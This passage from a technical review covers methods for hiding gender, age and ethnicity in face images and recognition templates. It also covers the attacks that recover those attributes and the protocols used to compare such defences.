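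DeepObfuscator's code was not public, so Jeong's team built a similar system, with a different encoder and no reconstruction network, and trained new attackers against it. The system detected smiles in 93.12% of cases, but one attacker predicted gender from its output with 87.21% accuracy. The design changes may explain part of the attacker's success, but the result casts serious doubt on the claim that DeepObfuscator reduced attackers to guessing.

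*Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that can be added to an existing split network without retraining the network. It reports that, under certain settings, the filter reduced the server's performance on its task by about 4% and the attacker's by more than 20%.

### The cost when the task and the attribute are correlated

DeepObfuscator hid gender less well when the server had more tasks to perform. The training classifier scored 58.85% for gender when detecting smiling was the only task, and 63.96% when detecting high cheekbones was added. Li's team attribute this to correlations between the allowed tasks and the private attribute.

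Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, prove that such correlations set a minimum cost. They measure an attacker's success by the inference advantage, ADV. This is the largest difference any classifier can achieve between how often it answers "woman" for women and how often it does so for men. An advantage of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction, so the best balanced accuracy is (1 + ADV)/2. Their theorem is

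Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½ (d − √ADV)²

Err₀ and Err₁ are the error rates on the allowed task for the two groups, here men and women. The Jensen–Shannon distance, d, measures how much the distribution of the allowed label differs between the groups; it is 0 if women and men smile equally often. The theorem applies when ADV is no larger than d².

Suppose 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a collection are smiling. Then d² is about 0.029 and d is about 0.17. If the features hide gender completely, ADV is 0 and the two error rates must add up to at least 1.45%, an average of about 0.7%.

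The real loss of accuracy is much larger. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men are smiling. If the features reveal nothing about gender, the server must answer "smiling" equally often for women and men. If it does so for 50 of each, it misses at least 10 smiling women and wrongly includes at least 10 men. If it does so for 60 of each, it can classify every woman correctly but must misclassify at least 20 men. Either way, at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

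The general form of this count, which follows from a step in Zhao's proof, is

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − ADV

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of men and women who smile. The table compares the two limits for the assumed smile rates.

| Attacker's best balanced accuracy for gender | Minimum average smile error, Zhao's theorem | Minimum average smile error, simple count |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 10% |
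| 51% | 0.02% | 9% |
| 55% | No limit | 5% |
| 60% | No limit | 0% |

The last row also shows how much a perfect smile detector reveals about gender. If a server guesses "woman" for every smiling face and "man" for every other, it will be right for about 60% of each group. No filter can prevent this without making the smile detector less accurate.

In the UTKFace data used in Zhao's experiments, one gender label applies to 54.4% of people aged 35 or under and 36.0% of older people. A service that detects gender from features that completely hide whether a person is over 35 must be wrong at least 9.2% of the time, averaged over the two age groups. The minimum error is only 1.8% for features that completely hide whether a person is white, because the gender balance hardly differs between white and non-white people.

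The paper also gives a minimum error rate for attackers, based on how much uncertainty about the attribute remains once they have the features. The team could not calculate that uncertainty exactly, so they estimated it from the loss of the best attacker they trained. A stronger attacker would have a lower loss, so the calculated minimum can be too high.

### Filtering without a list of private attributes

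DeepObfuscator protects only the attributes its developer names in advance, and it must be retrained from scratch for each new task. Users may also change their minds about what is private. *CLOAK* (2025), which filters phone and watch sensor readings rather than photos, therefore lets users name their private attributes and is designed to give the other attributes some protection.

Samragh, Triastcyn and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Information Obfuscation for Split Inference of Neural Networks*, describe a method that needs no list of attributes to hide, because the phone sends only the information that the server's first layer uses. Suppose the phone computes two features, 7 and 1, and that layer only adds them together. The phone can send 4 and 4 instead. The total is still 8, so a smile detector on the server gives the same answer, but the server can't tell how the original numbers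 differed.

A real layer computes many weighted sums. The standard technique of singular value decomposition splits the features into independent components and ranks them by how strongly the layer responds to them. The phone first removes every component that has no effect, which leaves accuracy unchanged. It then removes the weakest remaining components until accuracy has fallen as far as the user accepts. The proof that this is the best choice assumes that the features are uncorrelated and follow a bell curve, so the training loss includes extra terms that push the features towards that pattern.

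In a test on CelebA, the phone kept a single component for detecting smiles. The team trained a separate attacker for each hidden attribute and gave the attackers full knowledge of the method. The filter greatly reduced the attackers' accuracy for gender, heavy make-up, lipstick and attractiveness, but not for high cheekbones or an open mouth, which usually go with a smile. For comparison, the team trained an encoder against a gender classifier, much as DeepObfuscator does. That encoder hid gender but left make-up and lipstick readable.

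The test favours the method because a yes-or-no task needs very little information. Sending one component from the phone is close to sending the answer itself. A task such as recognising the person would need many more components, which would carry more attributes.

Photo editing needs most of the picture, so *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) covers only part of the face before a generative model edits the photo. To test the mask, it has large foundation models read attributes from the masked image. The F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection, fell from 0.88 to 0.36 for moustaches and from 0.87 to 0.50 for beards. The mask only partly protected traits that also show outside it.

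### Squeezing the features through a low-pass filter

Jeong's team limit how much the phone can send. Their encoder turns the photo into another image, and a low-pass filter then removes everything outside a small circle of low frequencies. Low frequencies are the broad changes in brightness across an image, while high frequencies carry the fine detail. With a radius of 0.01, the setting they used for faces, a 224 by 224 pixel image would keep 9 of its 50,176 frequencies in each colour channel. The result looks like blobs of colour, and the encoder has to learn to represent "smiling" with those blobs.

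The method still needs the private attribute to be specified, because the encoder trains against a classifier for that attribute, in this case gender. The filter also restricts all other information, but the team measured leakage only for gender.

| Method | Smiles detected correctly | Gender read correctly by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 85.38% | 91.71% |
| Low-pass filter alone | 63.69% | 76.52% |
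| Encoder trained against a gender classifier | 93.12% | 87.21% |
| DISCO, which removes selected feature channels | 91.00% | 61.20% |
| Encoder and low-pass filter | 93.27% | 61.60% |

DISCO and the filtered encoder have almost the same classifier scores, but they differed in a second test. The team trained a network to rebuild the photos and asked 30 people to judge the gender of the rebuilt faces. The participants were right more than 90% of the time for DISCO and 45.83% of the time for the filtered encoder. DISCO's features must therefore have held far more gender information than the classifier, which scored 61.20%, detected.

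The radius controls how much private information leaks. On FairFace, with gender as the allowed task and race as the private attribute, widening the radius from 0.01 to 0.03 raised the attacker's accuracy for race from 23.6% to 30.5%, while accuracy for gender stayed at about 89%.

### Keeping face recognition and hiding the picture

Pu and colleagues designed their privacy minimization transformation (PMT) for face recognition, so the features must still identify the person. The provider gives each user the first five layers of its network. The user's software starts with random noise and adjusts it until those layers produce almost the same features from it as from the real photo. The user then uploads either the adjusted noise or its features. The software needs no list of attributes to hide and no access to the rest of the provider's network.

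Most of the visible face disappears. On LFW, the similarity of photos rebuilt by the trained network fell from 0.99 to 0.03. The uploaded images also work mainly with the chosen provider. Images made for MobileFace gave 99.0% accuracy on that network and between 2.9% and 12.5% on four others.

The protection of attributes is much less convincing. Pu's team assume that an attacker who holds only features must rebuild the photo before reading attributes from it, but Li's team had trained a gender classifier directly on features. To test uploaded images, Pu's team used DeepFace, a ready-made attribute reader not trained on images that look like noise. Even so, its gender output for the uploaded LFW images had a similarity of 0.83 to its output for the original photos, compared with 0.90 for photos with ordinary noise added. The provider can read attributes more easily by running the rest of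 its network to get an embedding close to the usual one. Embeddings reveal gender, as earlier sections showed, so PMT hides the picture from the provider but probably not the attributes.

### Hiding identity and keeping attributes

Osia and colleagues reverse the usual aim with their Deep Private-Feature Extractor, which sends features that let a server predict gender, age or smiling but should not reveal who the person is. A shop could use this to count customers by age group without recognising them.

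One method takes a network that predicts attributes, cuts it at a chosen layer and compresses the output to 10 numbers. It then retrains the network so that the server can still predict the attributes, but photos of the same person are pushed apart and photos of different people are pulled together, the reverse of what face recognition training usually does. Finally, the phone adds random noise. More noise gives more privacy but less accuracy.

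Before noise was added, attribute accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the original network's. To measure privacy, the team ranked the 608 people in the test data by how likely each was to be the person in the photo. With enough noise to lower gender accuracy to 90%, the right person was on average about 30% of the way down the list (roughly 182nd), compared with 50% for random guessing.

Hiding identity became harder as the team made the features preserve more attributes, up to five: gender, age, smiling, big lips and big nose. Five yes-or-no attributes allow 32 combinations, so if people were spread evenly among them, knowing all five would narrow 608 people to 19, while knowing only gender would narrow them to 304. The proof that a template must reveal a person's fixed attributes doesn't show that features preserving those attributes must reveal identity, since knowing that someone is a woman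 doesn't determine who she is.

The team tested identity with these rankings and with a classifier that looks for the most similar features. They did not train a recognition network on the filtered features. FaceLinkGen later used that kind of attack to recover identities from other protected face data.

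## Recovering attributes that were meant to be hidden

A defence can fool every classifier its developers train and still leave the attribute recoverable, because attackers can use other methods. An attacker with a protected template can compare it with the templates of people whose gender is known, or try to rebuild the face from it. An attacker with an altered photo can undo part of the alteration.

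### Matching a template with labelled faces

Face recognition systems tend to score two strangers of the same gender as more alike than two of different genders, as Howard's team found with commercial algorithms. Osorio-Roig and colleagues based an attack on this tendency. They reasoned that protection is unlikely to remove it, because a system can keep recognising people only if pairs of faces that scored high before protection still score high afterwards, and some of those pairs are strangers.

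The attacker needs an intercepted template, a working copy of the protection software and face photos labelled by gender, about half of them of women. The software can be a black box. The attacker runs the photos through it, compares the intercepted template with each result and looks at the closest matches.

Suppose the five closest matches to the woman's template are a woman (similarity 0.44), a man (0.41), a woman (0.39), a woman (0.37) and a man (0.35). The vote is three to two, so the attacker records "woman". Another version averages the scores of the closest matches of each gender. The two closest women average 0.415 and the two closest men 0.38, which gives the same answer. A third version gives closer matches more weight. The set needs equal numbers of women and men because, in a set that is nine-tenths men, many of the closest matches would be men simply because there are more of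 them.

The team attacked PFRNet, which separates gender from identity, and PE-MIU, which shuffles blocks of the embedding. The attacker's photos always came from a different collection than the target's. For comparison, the team trained four ordinary classifiers (one nearest-neighbour and three support vector machines) on protected templates. The table shows the best result of each kind for gender.

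| Defence | Attacker's photos | Target's photos | Best ordinary classifier | Best nearest-match attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | LFW | Adience | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| PFRNet | Adience | CelebA | 63.2% | 82.2% |
| PFRNet | Adience | LFW | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| PFRNet | CelebA | Adience | 86.0% | 72.9% |
| PE-MIU | LFW | Adience | 64.1% | 90.8% |
| PE-MIU | LFW | ColorFeret | 70.9% | 87.4% |
| PE-MIU | Adience | LFW | 63.1% | 89.0% |
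| PE-MIU | Adience | ColorFeret | 62.1% | 83.3% |
| PE-MIU | ColorFeret | LFW | 57.6% | 94.4% |
| PE-MIU | ColorFeret | Adience | 59.2% | 89.7% |

The attack averaged about 89% against PE-MIU and 80% against PFRNet, so the team's headline figure of up to about 90% is closer to the PE-MIU result. The attack beat the ordinary classifiers by 16 to 37 points against PE-MIU, probably because it uses PE-MIU's own comparison method, which realigns the shuffled blocks, while ordinary classifiers receive them out of order.

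PFRNet's results are less one-sided. In the fourth row, a support vector machine did much better than the nearest-match attack. Osorio-Roig's team attribute the attack's weak result to PFRNet's training on CelebA photos, but the support vector machine also learned from CelebA templates and had its best result there. Leakage in that row is therefore 86.0%, the score of the stronger attacker. The team also understate how well ordinary classifiers did, quoting averages of 52.4% for PE-MIU and 65.2% for PFRNet, which are the scores of the worst of the four classifiers.

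The attack works only if the system gives higher similarity scores to strangers who share an attribute than to strangers who don't. It should fail against the iris recognition algorithm that Howard's team tested, although other researchers have trained classifiers to predict gender from iris images.

### Rebuilding the face from a shuffled template

An attacker can also use a network to reconstruct a face from an embedding, then look at the face or classify it. Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues (2023) tried this on PE-MIU in *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection*. They trained their reconstruction network only on ordinary embeddings, whereas FaceLinkGen trains on protected faces. They gave the network shuffled templates of people in LFW and counted how many of the reconstructed faces a recognition system accepted as the original person at a false match rate of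 0.1%. They also trained gender classifiers on ordinary embeddings and applied them to the reconstructed faces.

| Numbers in each block | Blocks | Possible orders | Rebuilt faces accepted, ArcFace | Rebuilt faces accepted, ElasticFace | Best gender accuracy, ElasticFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | – | – | 100% | 99.6% | 88% |
| 128 | 4 | 24 | 19.2% | 23.9% | 64% |
| 64 | 8 | 40,320 | 4.6% | 5.3% | 58% |
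| 32 | 16 | About 2 × 10¹³ | 0.6% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 16 | 32 | About 3 × 10³⁵ | 0.1% | 0.1% | 52% |

The team's headline success rate of about 98% comes from a different experiment, in which they moved only a few blocks. With two of eight blocks swapped, ElasticFace accepted 98.0% of the rebuilt faces and ArcFace accepted 89.0%. With four blocks moved, the rates were 75.3% and 60.5%, and with all eight moved they were almost zero.

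This experiment also explains most of the 19.2% in the table. Four blocks have 24 possible orders, of which one leaves every block in place, six swap two blocks, eight move three and nine move all four. The acceptance rates were 60.6%, 8.8% and 0.03% for two, three and four moved blocks. Weighting these by how often each case occurs gives about 22%, close to the measured 19.2%. The network succeeds mostly when the shuffle moves few blocks, so random shuffling into many blocks does defeat a network that has no information about the shuffling.

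An attacker who knows about the shuffling can put the blocks back in order. The attacker can reverse the shuffle if they have its random seed, or try all 24 orders if there are only four blocks. Öztürk and colleagues built an attack that needs neither the seed nor a small number of blocks. It uses a statistical model of ordinary embeddings to work out where each block belongs, and it succeeds when blocks hold at least 32 numbers. PE-MIU's gender leakage then comes within 11 points of that of unprotected embeddings, whereas the 2023 study found gender accuracy of only 50% to 55% at that block size.

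### Encrypting the template

Osorio-Roig's team consider whether older methods of protecting a whole template would stop the nearest-match attack. One such method, cancelable biometrics, transforms the template with a secret key. An attacker without the key can't produce comparable templates on their own computer and would have to submit labelled photos to the live system, but the attack still works for someone who has the key.

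A biometric cryptosystem releases a stored key if the face matches and reports failure otherwise. It returns no similarity score, so the attacker learns something only when the system falsely accepts one of the labelled strangers. That can happen often, because the attacker has many strangers to try. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the system accepted the closest stranger for anywhere from almost none to about 61% of templates, depending on the photo collections.

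Homomorphic encryption lets a server compare encrypted templates without decrypting them, and only the holder of the private key can read the resulting score. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) reports that shortening the embeddings, adding noise under differential privacy and applying the template protection method PolyProtect all left substantial soft-biometric leakage when used without encryption. Classifiers performed at chance level on encrypted embeddings.

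Encryption protects a stolen database as long as the key stays secret, but whoever holds the key can decrypt a template and infer the attributes from it. A bank that has the key could still infer a customer's age against her wishes, for example. Attribute removal is therefore still useful, and some researchers combine it with encryption, as Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2025) do in *Cancelable Face Biometrics With Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement*.

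### Restoring an altered photo

Attackers can recover hidden attributes by repairing a photo before classifying it. A perturbation relies on the combined effect of thousands of small changes, so removing some of them may be enough. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, the perturbation lowered the woman's score for "wears glasses" by 0.78, from 0.6 to −0.18. If a repair removes a third of that effect, the score rises to 0.08 and the classifier again labels her as wearing glasses.

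In *PrivacyProber*, Rot, Peer and Štruc (2022) tested whether attributes hidden by several image-based methods could be recovered. Their framework restores the photo, for example by removing noise, repainting missing parts (inpainting) or rebuilding the picture from its basic structure, and then measures how well a classifier reads the attribute. In experiments on LFW, MUCT and Adience, they recovered a considerable amount of the hidden information from every method, though the amount differed significantly between methods.

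Later developers have tested their own tools with the framework. Of its attacks, inpainting did the most damage to Invisible-Face. PriDSS, which merges two faces, lost very little to the three attacks its developers tried. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a repair can remove a faint pattern but can't restore skin or a beard that a generator has replaced. This advantage applies only to repairs, and a classifier trained on the generator's own output might still find traces of the original attribute.

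### Detecting that a photo was altered

The same repairs can reveal that somebody has altered a photo. *Detecting Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Rot, Peer and Štruc, 2022) describes a test called PREM, which repairs a photo with super-resolution, a method that redraws an image in finer detail, and measures how much the output of a gender classifier changes. For example, the classifier might give an altered photo of a woman a 10% probability of "woman" before the repair and 70% afterwards. Such a large change suggests that the repair undid an alteration, since an unaltered photo might only go from 95% to 96%.

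PREM needs no examples of altered photos. The team compared it with a support vector machine trained on photos altered by FlowSAN, which combines several semi-adversarial networks. They tested both on photos altered by FlowSAN, by FGSM, and by the method of Chhabra and colleagues. The support vector machine detected FlowSAN photos almost perfectly but did worse on photos altered by the other two methods, where PREM was stronger. PREM was weakest on FlowSAN photos from the Adience collection. Multiplying the two detectors' scores detected FlowSAN photos almost perfectly on all three collections, and matched PREM on LFW and MUCT photos altered by the other methods.

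PREM missed altered photos with visible flaws that super-resolution couldn't repair, because the classifier's output then barely changed. It also flagged some untouched photos that were blurred or noisy, because super-resolution improved them enough to change the output.

Detection matters most for defences that flip an attribute with two values. A scraper who collects photos from many sources doesn't know which ones a tool has altered, and reversing every "man" to "woman" would mislabel the untouched ones. With a reliable detector, the scraper can reverse only the altered photos' labels. Detection helps less against ambiguous photos such as those InfoScrub produces.

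### Training the attacker after the defence

Each attack described so far had its own targets and photo collections. Öztürk's team compared ten earlier methods, their own method TEMPER and two simple controls under one protocol to find out which template methods hide an attribute with acceptable trade-offs. They trained every method on the photo collection VGGFace2, then measured gender leakage on IJB-C and ethnicity leakage on RFW, a collection with four ethnic groups. They defined leakage as the balanced accuracy of the strongest of four kinds of attacker: logistic regression, a neural network with four hidden layers, a nearest-neighbour vote and a support vector machine.

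The team also tested whether the classifier a defence trains against can measure leakage. In a variant of TEMPER, they added random noise to each template before passing it to that classifier, but the system would store the template without the noise. At four settings from weak to strong privacy, the training classifier predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of at most 51.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network trained afterwards on the stored templates reached at least 62.2%, so reporting only the training classifier's results would have hidden this leakage.

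A badly trained attacker can be just as misleading. At one setting, the variant's templates all pointed in nearly the same direction. A deep network trained on them without rescaling the values or weighting the two genders equally put every face in the larger class. This failure came from the training, so the team rescaled the inputs and balanced the classes for every attacker they trained.

An attacker's success and failure therefore carry different weight. The team prove that

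I(C; R) ≥ H(C) − loss

where I(C; R) is the information that template R contains about attribute C, H(C) is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone sees the template, and the loss is the attacker's average cross-entropy on new data. With equal numbers of women and men, H(C) is 1 bit. If an attacker's loss is 0.7 bits, the template must contain at least 0.3 bits about gender. If the loss is 1 bit, the formula says only that the information is at least zero, which is always true.

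### Linear and nonlinear attackers

LEACE erases the part of an embedding that linear classifiers can use. After LEACE, the balanced accuracy of logistic regression for gender fell from 65.1% to 48.0%. The neural network scored 95.8% on the original embeddings and 96.0% after LEACE, so the erasure gave no protection against it. Logistic regression was a weak attack even on unprotected embeddings, perhaps because it was trained on VGGFace2 and tested on the different photos in IJB-C.

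Several methods with good published results did poorly against all four attackers. No setting of SensitiveNets or INLP brought gender leakage below 92%, although the SensitiveNets paper had reported gender accuracy below 60%. PFRNet got below 92% only by ruining recognition, accepting fewer than 0.1% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of 0.1%. Öztürk's team rebuilt SensitiveNets and PFRNet from their papers because neither has public code, so differences in the rebuilt versions could explain some of the gap from the published results.

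The nearest-neighbour vote in this protocol is similar to the nearest-match attack. Some TEMPER settings kept leakage under 52.5% against this vote and the other three attackers while still recognising most people, so the attack can be avoided. It is most dangerous to methods that preserve nearly all the similarities in the original embeddings, including those between strangers.

### Comparing with a shorter template

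The two controls use no gender labels. One keeps the k directions in which embeddings vary most (PCA truncation), and the other keeps k randomly chosen embedding dimensions. A method that deliberately removes gender should do better than either.

Between 54.6% and 91.0% gender leakage, the controls did at least as well as every setting of IVE, Multi-IVE, DVPF and PASS, except for three settings of IVE. They accepted at least as many same-person pairs with no more leakage, at all four false match rates tested. DVPF is an encoder that limits the information its output carries about the attribute, and PASS trains a transform against several classifiers.

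Results for Multi-IVE, which deletes the components most informative about the attribute, show why a control is necessary. An operator could get a better result by storing a shorter template and ignoring gender labels. PCA truncation to 42 numbers had a gender leakage of 70.7% and accepted 92.0% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of 0.1%, against 75.2% and 90.2% for Multi-IVE with 128 of 512 components left. Multi-IVE did leak less than PCA truncation to the same length, which leaked 93.4%.

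TEMPER does gain from its labels. After PCA truncation to 22 numbers, 82.3% of same-person pairs were accepted and leakage was 58.4%. Training from that starting point lowered leakage to 52.2% and left recognition about the same. Shortening still accounts for more than 80% of TEMPER's total leakage reduction at this length.

### Recognition left near chance level

The highest of several noisy scores is usually a little above the true value, so the team counted gender leakage of up to 52.5% as near chance. For each leakage limit, the table shows each method's highest true match rate on IJB-C at a false match rate of 0.1%. With unprotected embeddings, the system accepted 97.6% of same-person pairs, and gender leakage was 96.0%.

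| Method | Leakage up to 52.5% | Leakage up to 60% | Leakage up to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% | 87.9% | 94.6% |
| Multi-IVE | 15.7% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| DVPF | 8.2% | 32.7% | 65.8% |
| PCA truncation | 5.1% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Random numbers kept | 4.0% | 69.1% | 79.0% |

FaRM, a method designed for text, was the best earlier method near chance. At the stricter false match rate of 0.01%, TEMPER accepted 71.0% of same-person pairs and FaRM 64.2%, compared with 96.3% for unprotected embeddings. With ethnicity leakage near chance, TEMPER accepted 79.6% at a false match rate of 0.1%, while no earlier method accepted more than 20.8%. But as the section on templates described, TEMPER's ethnicity result didn't hold against attackers trained on photos more like the test photos, where it leaked more than PE-MIU, FaRM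 and Multi-IVE at the looser thresholds.

TEMPER's developers ran the comparison, and its design somewhat favours their method. They chose each method's best settings on the test data, which helps methods with more settings to choose from. They trained 35 versions of TEMPER for gender but 15 of FaRM, and ran PE-MIU with five block sizes. When attribute recovery was near chance, TEMPER's lead over the next-best method persisted after they resampled the test subjects and after they retrained TEMPER from different random starts.

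Even in the best result, the system rejects 17.6% of logins by genuine users, up from 2.4%, which is a serious drawback for an operator.

### Why the match rate has to be strict

A lenient measure would not show most of that loss in recognition performance. On LFW, researchers usually report plain accuracy on a balanced list of pairs. By that measure, TEMPER scored 97.2% when it reduced gender prediction to near chance, compared with 99.8% without removal.

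The study of the nearest-match attack shows how easily this goes wrong. Osorio-Roig's team write that, at a practical false match rate of 0.1%, PE-MIU rejects only about 0.17% of same-person pairs on LFW and 2.35% on Adience. Its equal error rates there were 0.64% and 4.72%. A system can reject fewer genuine pairs than at its equal error rate only by letting in more impostors, so the quoted figures must belong to a looser threshold, and they fit a false match rate of 10%. At 0.1%, the team's own measurements give 2.2% on LFW and 63.7% on Adience. (The unprotected system also rejected 63.7% on Adience, so the difficulty lies in the photos.)

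Strict match rates also reveal templates that hide gender only by losing the information needed to recognise people. At its strongest privacy setting, one version of DVPF gave same-person pairs and pairs of strangers the same average similarity, 0.995. Gender could be predicted only at about chance level, but the system could recognise almost nobody. Öztürk's team call this representation collapse.

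### Fairness between groups

Hiding gender made false match rates more equal between women and men, and hiding ethnicity made them more equal between ethnic groups. With unprotected embeddings and one threshold for everyone, the system falsely matched Asian strangers at 1.69 times the average rate for the four ethnic groups and Caucasian strangers at 0.33 times, a fivefold difference. With TEMPER, the figures were 1.19 and 0.76. The Gini index, which is 0 when all groups have the same error rate, fell from 0.30 to 0.12 for ethnicity and from 0.29 to 0.04 for gender.

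These results come from settings with 57.0% leakage for gender and 36.2% for ethnicity, so they don't require reducing leakage to chance. Other methods that still recognised people at similar leakage also narrowed the gaps in false matches, with one exception for ethnicity. As with gender, TEMPER made false matches rarer but false rejections more common in every ethnic group, which helps people the system used to confuse with strangers but not those it now locks out.

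### Rules for splitting the data

The evaluation protocols of Terhörst and colleagues specify who may learn from which photos. In the strict version, the developer trains the defence on one part of the data and tunes it on another. The defence then transforms the remaining people's templates, and the tester splits these into three parts for training the attackers, tuning them and measuring leakage. No person appears in more than one part of the data.

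This takes a lot of labelled data. A looser version trains the attackers on the same people as the defence, but this may overstate the protection because the defence has already been fitted to those people. Defences with no training stage, such as PE-MIU, need only the three-way split.

Terhörst's team recommend four standard attackers: a random forest, a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier and logistic regression. They train each one on original templates and again on protected ones, so the difference in performance measures the defence rather than the difficulty of the photos. For altered images they add convolutional networks, and note that human judges can help but may overlook traces a machine would find. Standard attackers are only a minimum test. In the first table, classifiers of this kind scored 58% to 71% on PE-MIU, while an attack built around PE-MIU's comparison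 method scored 83% to 94%.

To sum up a defence in one number, the protocols suggest the privacy gain identity loss coefficient:

PIC = (AE′ − AE)/AE − (RE′ − RE)/RE

AE and AE′ are the attacker's error rates for the attribute before and after protection, and RE and RE′ are the corresponding recognition error rates. A higher value is better. Partial removal of the attribute also raises the value, which can produce odd rankings. The following values come from applying the formula to the gender results of Öztürk's team, with templates of 42 numbers and recognition measured at a false match rate of 0.1%.

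| Template | Gender error | Recognition error | PIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 4.0% | 2.4% | 0 |
| PCA truncation | 29.3% | 8.0% | 4.0 |
| TEMPER, weak privacy setting | 45.5% | 7.9% | 8.1 |
| TEMPER, stronger privacy setting | 48.3% | 19.0% | 4.2 |

PCA truncation lets an attacker identify gender correctly 71% of the time, yet its coefficient is almost the same as that of a template that limits the attacker to 52%. The coefficient also depends on how small the original errors were, because dividing by 2.4% turns a modest rise in rejections into a large penalty. Readers therefore need both error rates to know what a defence did.

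### Partial removal and mass profiling

Defenders of these methods can reply that a method can be worth using even if classifiers still do better than chance. Meden, Peer and colleagues (2021) attribute the danger to scale, because people upload billions of face images to social media every month and companies can use these collections to infer sensitive information and profile individuals. As with pixel perturbations, errors in many of the inferred labels would make such profiles less useful.

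The argument is strongest for small groups. Suppose 5% of the people in a database belong to a minority, and an attacker correctly classifies 96% of members and 96% of non-members. About 56% of the people labelled as members would then be members. If a defence lowers both accuracies to 70%, that share drops to about 11%. An attacker who sent hostile messages to everyone labelled as a member, for example, would reach about eight outsiders for every member.

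Even when partly hiding gender makes a classifier less accurate for individuals, its labels can still reveal the share of women in a group. Suppose 40% of a shop's customers are women and the classifier is right 70% of the time for each gender. It labels 46% of the customers as women (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3). An analyst who knows the error rates can calculate the true share as (0.46 − 0.30)/(0.70 − 0.30), which is 40%. Partial removal therefore does little to stop a company from learning the make-up of a crowd.

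It also adds less to the attacker's work than the reply suggests. The nearest-match attack needs only one labelled set, which the attacker can reuse on any number of templates protected by the same software. Restoring photos takes some computing for each image but no human labour. Most of the deterrent has to come from the remaining errors, which better attacks can later reduce.
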